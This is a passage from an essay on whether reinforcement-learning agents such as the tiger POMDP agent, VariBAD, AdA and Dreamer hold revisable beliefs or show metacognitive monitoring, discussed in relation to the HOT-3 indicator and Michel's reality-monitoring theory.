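| five from the left | over 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The agent assigns a higher probability to its hearing being good when the sounds agree, and a lower one when they conflict. It now needs to hear five sounds from the same side, instead of two, before opening the opposite door has a positive expected reward. Opening a door also gives the agent evidence about its hearing. If it opened the right-hand door after two sounds from the left and met the tiger, the probability it assigns to good hearing would fall to 0.08.

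In *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau developed a general version in which any of the probabilities in $T$ and $O$ can be unknown. The agent represents what it knows about them as counts. In their tiger experiment, it starts as if it had already heard the tiger on the correct side five times out of eight, an accuracy of 62.5%, though the true accuracy is 85%. Suppose it now hears a sound from the left. If the tiger is on the left, the count for that side becomes six correct out of nine. If the tiger is on the right, the count for that side becomes five correct out of nine. The agent can't tell which side the tiger is on, so it keeps both sets of counts, each paired with a location for the tiger and a probability.

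The combinations can multiply at every step, so the researchers used approximations. Over 100 episodes, the agent's model of its hearing became more accurate and its rewards improved. The agent did well even when it kept only the two most probable combinations after each update.

These agents keep a single estimate of both the present situation and parts of the model that would otherwise be fixed. They meet part of the sceptic's demand for holism because a sound can change the agent's estimates of where the tiger is, how reliable its own hearing is, and how much weight earlier sounds deserve.

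### The boundary moves but does not disappear

The agent that doesn't know how accurate its hearing is would cope better with the faulty pipe. After 100 sounds split almost evenly between the doors, it would conclude that its hearing was useless and give each door a probability of about one half, but it would still be certain that there was a tiger behind one of them.

Ross, Pineau and colleagues explain in a longer treatment of the method that the agent's probabilities converge on the true parameters only if its initial probabilities don't rule them out. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) considers an agent that allows only for A and B when the truth is C. The agent becomes certain of whichever of the two is closer to C in KL divergence.

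The closest model an agent allows for may still lead it to choose badly. Suppose that hearing is 70% accurate, but the agent considers only 85% and 50%. If it listens to one tiger for long enough, it becomes certain that the accuracy is 85%, the slightly closer value. After two agreeing sounds from the next tiger, it expects to gain 6.7 by opening the opposite door. But the probability that the tiger is on the side the sounds indicate is only 0.84, so opening that door loses about 7 on average.

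Which model is closest to the truth also depends on what the agent does. If it heard just two sounds from each of many tigers and never found out where they had been, it could judge its hearing only by how often the two sounds agreed. They would agree 58% of the time, which is nearer to the 50% expected if its hearing were useless than to the 74.5% expected if it were good, so the same agent in the same world would become certain that its hearing was useless. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) gives a general account of this effect, in which the agent comes to believe the models closest to the truth given how often it has taken each action.

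People are also limited to the possibilities they can think of, so having some such limit doesn't rule out belief. But people can think of new kinds of possibility. A courier who has only considered whether the lift is working or broken can come to suspect that someone has sealed off the floor. In a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, only the engineer can add a new kind of possibility.

### Learning how to update

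Exact calculation is feasible only in small problems, and it requires someone to specify which facts are unknown. In *meta-learning*, researchers instead train an agent on many related tasks, so that it learns to find out how each new one differs.

In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) built an agent with three parts. A recurrent encoder takes in the history of the current task and outputs a probability distribution over a short code for the task. A decoder uses the code to predict states and rewards, including ones the agent has not reached yet. The policy receives the present state and the mean and spread of the distribution, so it can act differently when it is less sure, whereas Dreamer's actor receives one sample. Zintgraf and colleagues found that they usually didn't need to let the policy's reward-seeking updates change the encoder. Leaving the encoder out of those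 updates keeps the agent's estimate of its task fairly separate from its choice of actions, although the decoder still has to predict rewards.

One test was a grid of 25 squares with a hidden goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and lost 0.1 for each step elsewhere. It searched the squares systematically, and its decoder assigned zero probability to squares the agent had already visited. Once the agent found the goal, the spread of the distribution dropped almost to zero. From the third attempt onwards, the agent did as well as one that knew the goal's position from the start. Its weights did not change during the test. Training had fixed the procedure for updating, and the updates took place in the recurrent network's activity.

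This blurs the line between a state estimate and a standing model. "The goal is in the top right corner" is a lasting fact about the task, yet the agent learns it within one task and stores it in the same way as a passing fact. But the training tasks still limit what the agent can infer, even though nobody gave it a fixed list of hypotheses. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that if a new task falls outside the range of the training tasks, the inference will be wrong and the policy won't be able to interpret the result.

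### AdA and its successors

Training on a much wider range of tasks should extend those limits. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tested this with AdA (Adaptive Agent) in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task has its own layout, goal and rules for what happens when objects touch. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish on contact and leave a purple cube. The designers can hide some or all of the rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

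AdA gets several trials at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every trial, but AdA's memory resets only after the last one. The memory is a transformer that can draw on about 1,800 time steps in the main experiments. Its output goes to networks that choose actions and estimate values, and to a small model that predicts rewards, values and actions up to four steps ahead. Like MuZero's model, this small model does not have to predict what the agent will see.

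The training also depended on two other techniques. An automatic curriculum selected tasks from a pool of 25 billion, choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point. A smaller, already trained network guided AdA for its first 4 billion steps. Without that guidance, a large version of AdA did worse than a small one.

When the team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks without changing its weights, its score improved with extra trials on more than 80% of them. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players. In one task, where combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end, it tried different combinations, found the one that worked, and then repeated it more efficiently. When a more expert agent controlled AdA's body for the first trial to demonstrate a task, AdA did better afterwards than it would have done alone, although it had never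 trained with demonstrations.

The tiger agent could not use the zookeeper's note because no engineer had provided for it. The demonstration result shows that AdA can use at least one kind of evidence that its training did not include. However, AdA failed at a task that people could solve, in which one object served as a tool for moving another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations sometimes helped AdA a great deal, but they could not make up for gaps in the range of tasks it had trained on.

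AdA is a better candidate than Dreamer for having beliefs about how the world works that it can revise while acting. It can discover that yellow spheres and black cubes make purple cubes, and act on this within a minute. But it loses the discovery when the series of trials ends. The goal also stays the same throughout a series, so the results don't show that AdA could use a discovered rule for a different purpose, which the planning criterion requires and the sceptic looks for.

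Descriptions of AdA differ on what form its knowledge takes. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) describe it as a transformer version of VariBAD with an explicit distribution over tasks. But the design in the AdA team's own paper has no such component between the memory and the networks that use it, so any probabilities would have to be implicit in the memory's activity, as in the recurrent networks that matched ideal Bayesian agents on slot machines.

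Hoppmann and Scholz also describe AMAGO, a later and more flexible agent. It converts any kind of observation into a vector of fixed size, so researchers can move it between environments by changing only the part that processes the observations. Designs after AMAGO arrange transformers in layers that compare whole episodes with one another, which lets them learn from less experience with smaller networks. Hoppmann and Scholz add that large transformers learn to adapt in this way even when nobody designed them to.

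### Is a doubtful sensor a case of metacognition?

The second clause of HOT-3 requires an agent to update its beliefs according to the outputs of metacognitive monitoring. When the tiger agent doesn't know how accurate its hearing is, it estimates its sensor's reliability and gives less weight to sounds it has reason to doubt, which seems a lot like such monitoring.

An engineer can make the resemblance closer by having the agent assess each sound separately. Hearing that is 85% accurate is equivalent to a mixture in which 70% of sounds come from the tiger and 30% are noise, half of which falls on the correct side by luck. If the hidden state includes whether each sound came from the tiger, the filter gives the first sound a 0.70 probability of being genuine. A second sound from the same side raises this to 0.80, and one from the other side lowers it to 0.41. This probability plays the same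 role as the tag on each percept in perceptual reality monitoring theory.

The filter treats "this sound was genuine" just as it treats "the tiger is on the left", as something the agent can't see and has to infer. An agent that relied on a colleague's radio messages would do the same calculation about the colleague, and we wouldn't call that metacognition. In Michel's account, the monitor's output refers to one of the system's own representations and classifies it as reliable or as internally generated, whereas the filter's variable need only refer to the cause of a noise.

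The mathematics is the same whether the noise comes from the pipes or from the agent's own circuits, so we can't use it to choose between these answers. It seems more useful to ask how widely the agent applies its doubts. If it also listened for the lift's bell, and several wrong guesses about tigers made it distrust the bell too, it would be tracking the reliability of its hearing and not just learning about tigers. An engineer could build this by letting one variable for hearing affect both tasks. I would count that as a simple form of monitoring, though the agent still wouldn't have a representation that refers to its own percepts.

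Some behavioural measures would not detect the difference. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) uses a score for how well a system's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes, where 0.5 is chance. Suppose the ordinary tiger agent, which never questions its hearing, has to name the tiger's door after one sound in half the cases and after two agreeing sounds in the rest. It would score about 0.68, because it is more often right when its probability is 0.97 than when it is 0.85. The paper also tests its own agent more directly, by disabling a part that represents the agent itself. The tiger agent could not be tested this way because it has no such part.

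### Percepts that won't go away

On Michel's theory, a stubborn disposition to believe remains even when a person knows better. A Bayesian filter seems to have nothing like this disposition, because contrary evidence can remove almost all of a percept's influence. Suppose the tiger agent hears one sound from the left and then five from the right. The probability that the tiger is on the left is about 0.1%, and without the first sound it would have been about 0.02%. The first sound still carries as much weight as any other, but it no longer makes a practical difference. If the agent could look behind the door and see the tiger for certain, the sound would make no difference at all.

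One could reply that the filter is stubborn in how it responds to new sounds, but this is true only of the agent with fixed hearing. Even when that agent is almost sure the tiger is on the right, a sound from the left multiplies its odds in favour of "left" by 5.7, whatever else it has concluded. When an agent that can doubt its hearing is 99% sure its hearing is useless, the same sound multiplies the odds by only about 1.01. So the agent that is better at judging its own sensor is less like Michel's perceiver, because a signal has almost no effect on it once it knows the signal is unreliable.

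Whether this counts against the filter depends on how one reads HOT-3. A filter that weights each sound by its estimated reliability meets the indicator as worded. But if the indicator also requires the persistence that Michel describes, the agent must have a monitor whose output its other beliefs can't override, and an ideal reasoner wouldn't need one.

Trained networks may come closer to this by accident. AdA's visual encoder processes each image before the memory receives it, and the memory cannot change that processing. If the encoder made purple cubes look black in a certain light, it would keep doing so after AdA had learned from experience that they were purple, though the memory might learn to allow for the error. The illusion would persist without a monitor tagging the signal as reliable.

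### Observed and imagined states in Dreamer

Reality monitoring solves a problem that arises when a system uses the same resources to perceive and to imagine, as Dreamer does. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) explains that the state DreamerV3 computes from an image has the same form as the state it predicts without one. In either case, the actor receives a latent state with no label for its source. The program calls the part that reads the camera when the agent acts and the part that predicts when it imagines.

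A functionalist might say that the program's control flow tells imagined states apart from observed ones, because it keeps imagined states from moving the robot's wheels. But it does this without examining the states. Michel's monitor has to work out where a signal came from, using cues such as how predictable the signal is and whether it changes with the person's intentions. It can get this wrong, which explains why people sometimes take an imagined sound for a real one. Dreamer's program can't make this mistake, because it never judges where a state came from. The control flow also offers no protection against a faulty camera, because it classes every image as an observation, however corrupted. Dreamer may still learn to rely less on bad images if its training includes them.

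As training improves Dreamer's world model, a monitor would find less evidence in a latent state of whether it was imagined. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* describes the aim as aligning imagination with reality, and the dynamics loss moves predicted states towards observed ones. The agent does compute the KL divergence between what it predicted and what it inferred from the image, but it uses this as a training loss and doesn't pass it to the actor. During imagination, there is no image to compare with the prediction.

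Dreamer could use a monitor while learning, though not while acting. The actor learns from imagined rewards much as it would from real ones, so a convincing error in the world model can change how it behaves from then on. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* addresses this by adding a signal for how far to trust an imagined state. It tests the signal on DreamerV3 and three other world models, and compares it with measures already available from such models, including their prediction errors and how spread out their probabilities are. Unlike ordinary Dreamer, an agent that relied on such a signal would assess its own internal states, and the assessment would affect what it does. But the agent would be assessing only how trustworthy an imagined state is, and the program's control flow would still determine whether the state was imagined.
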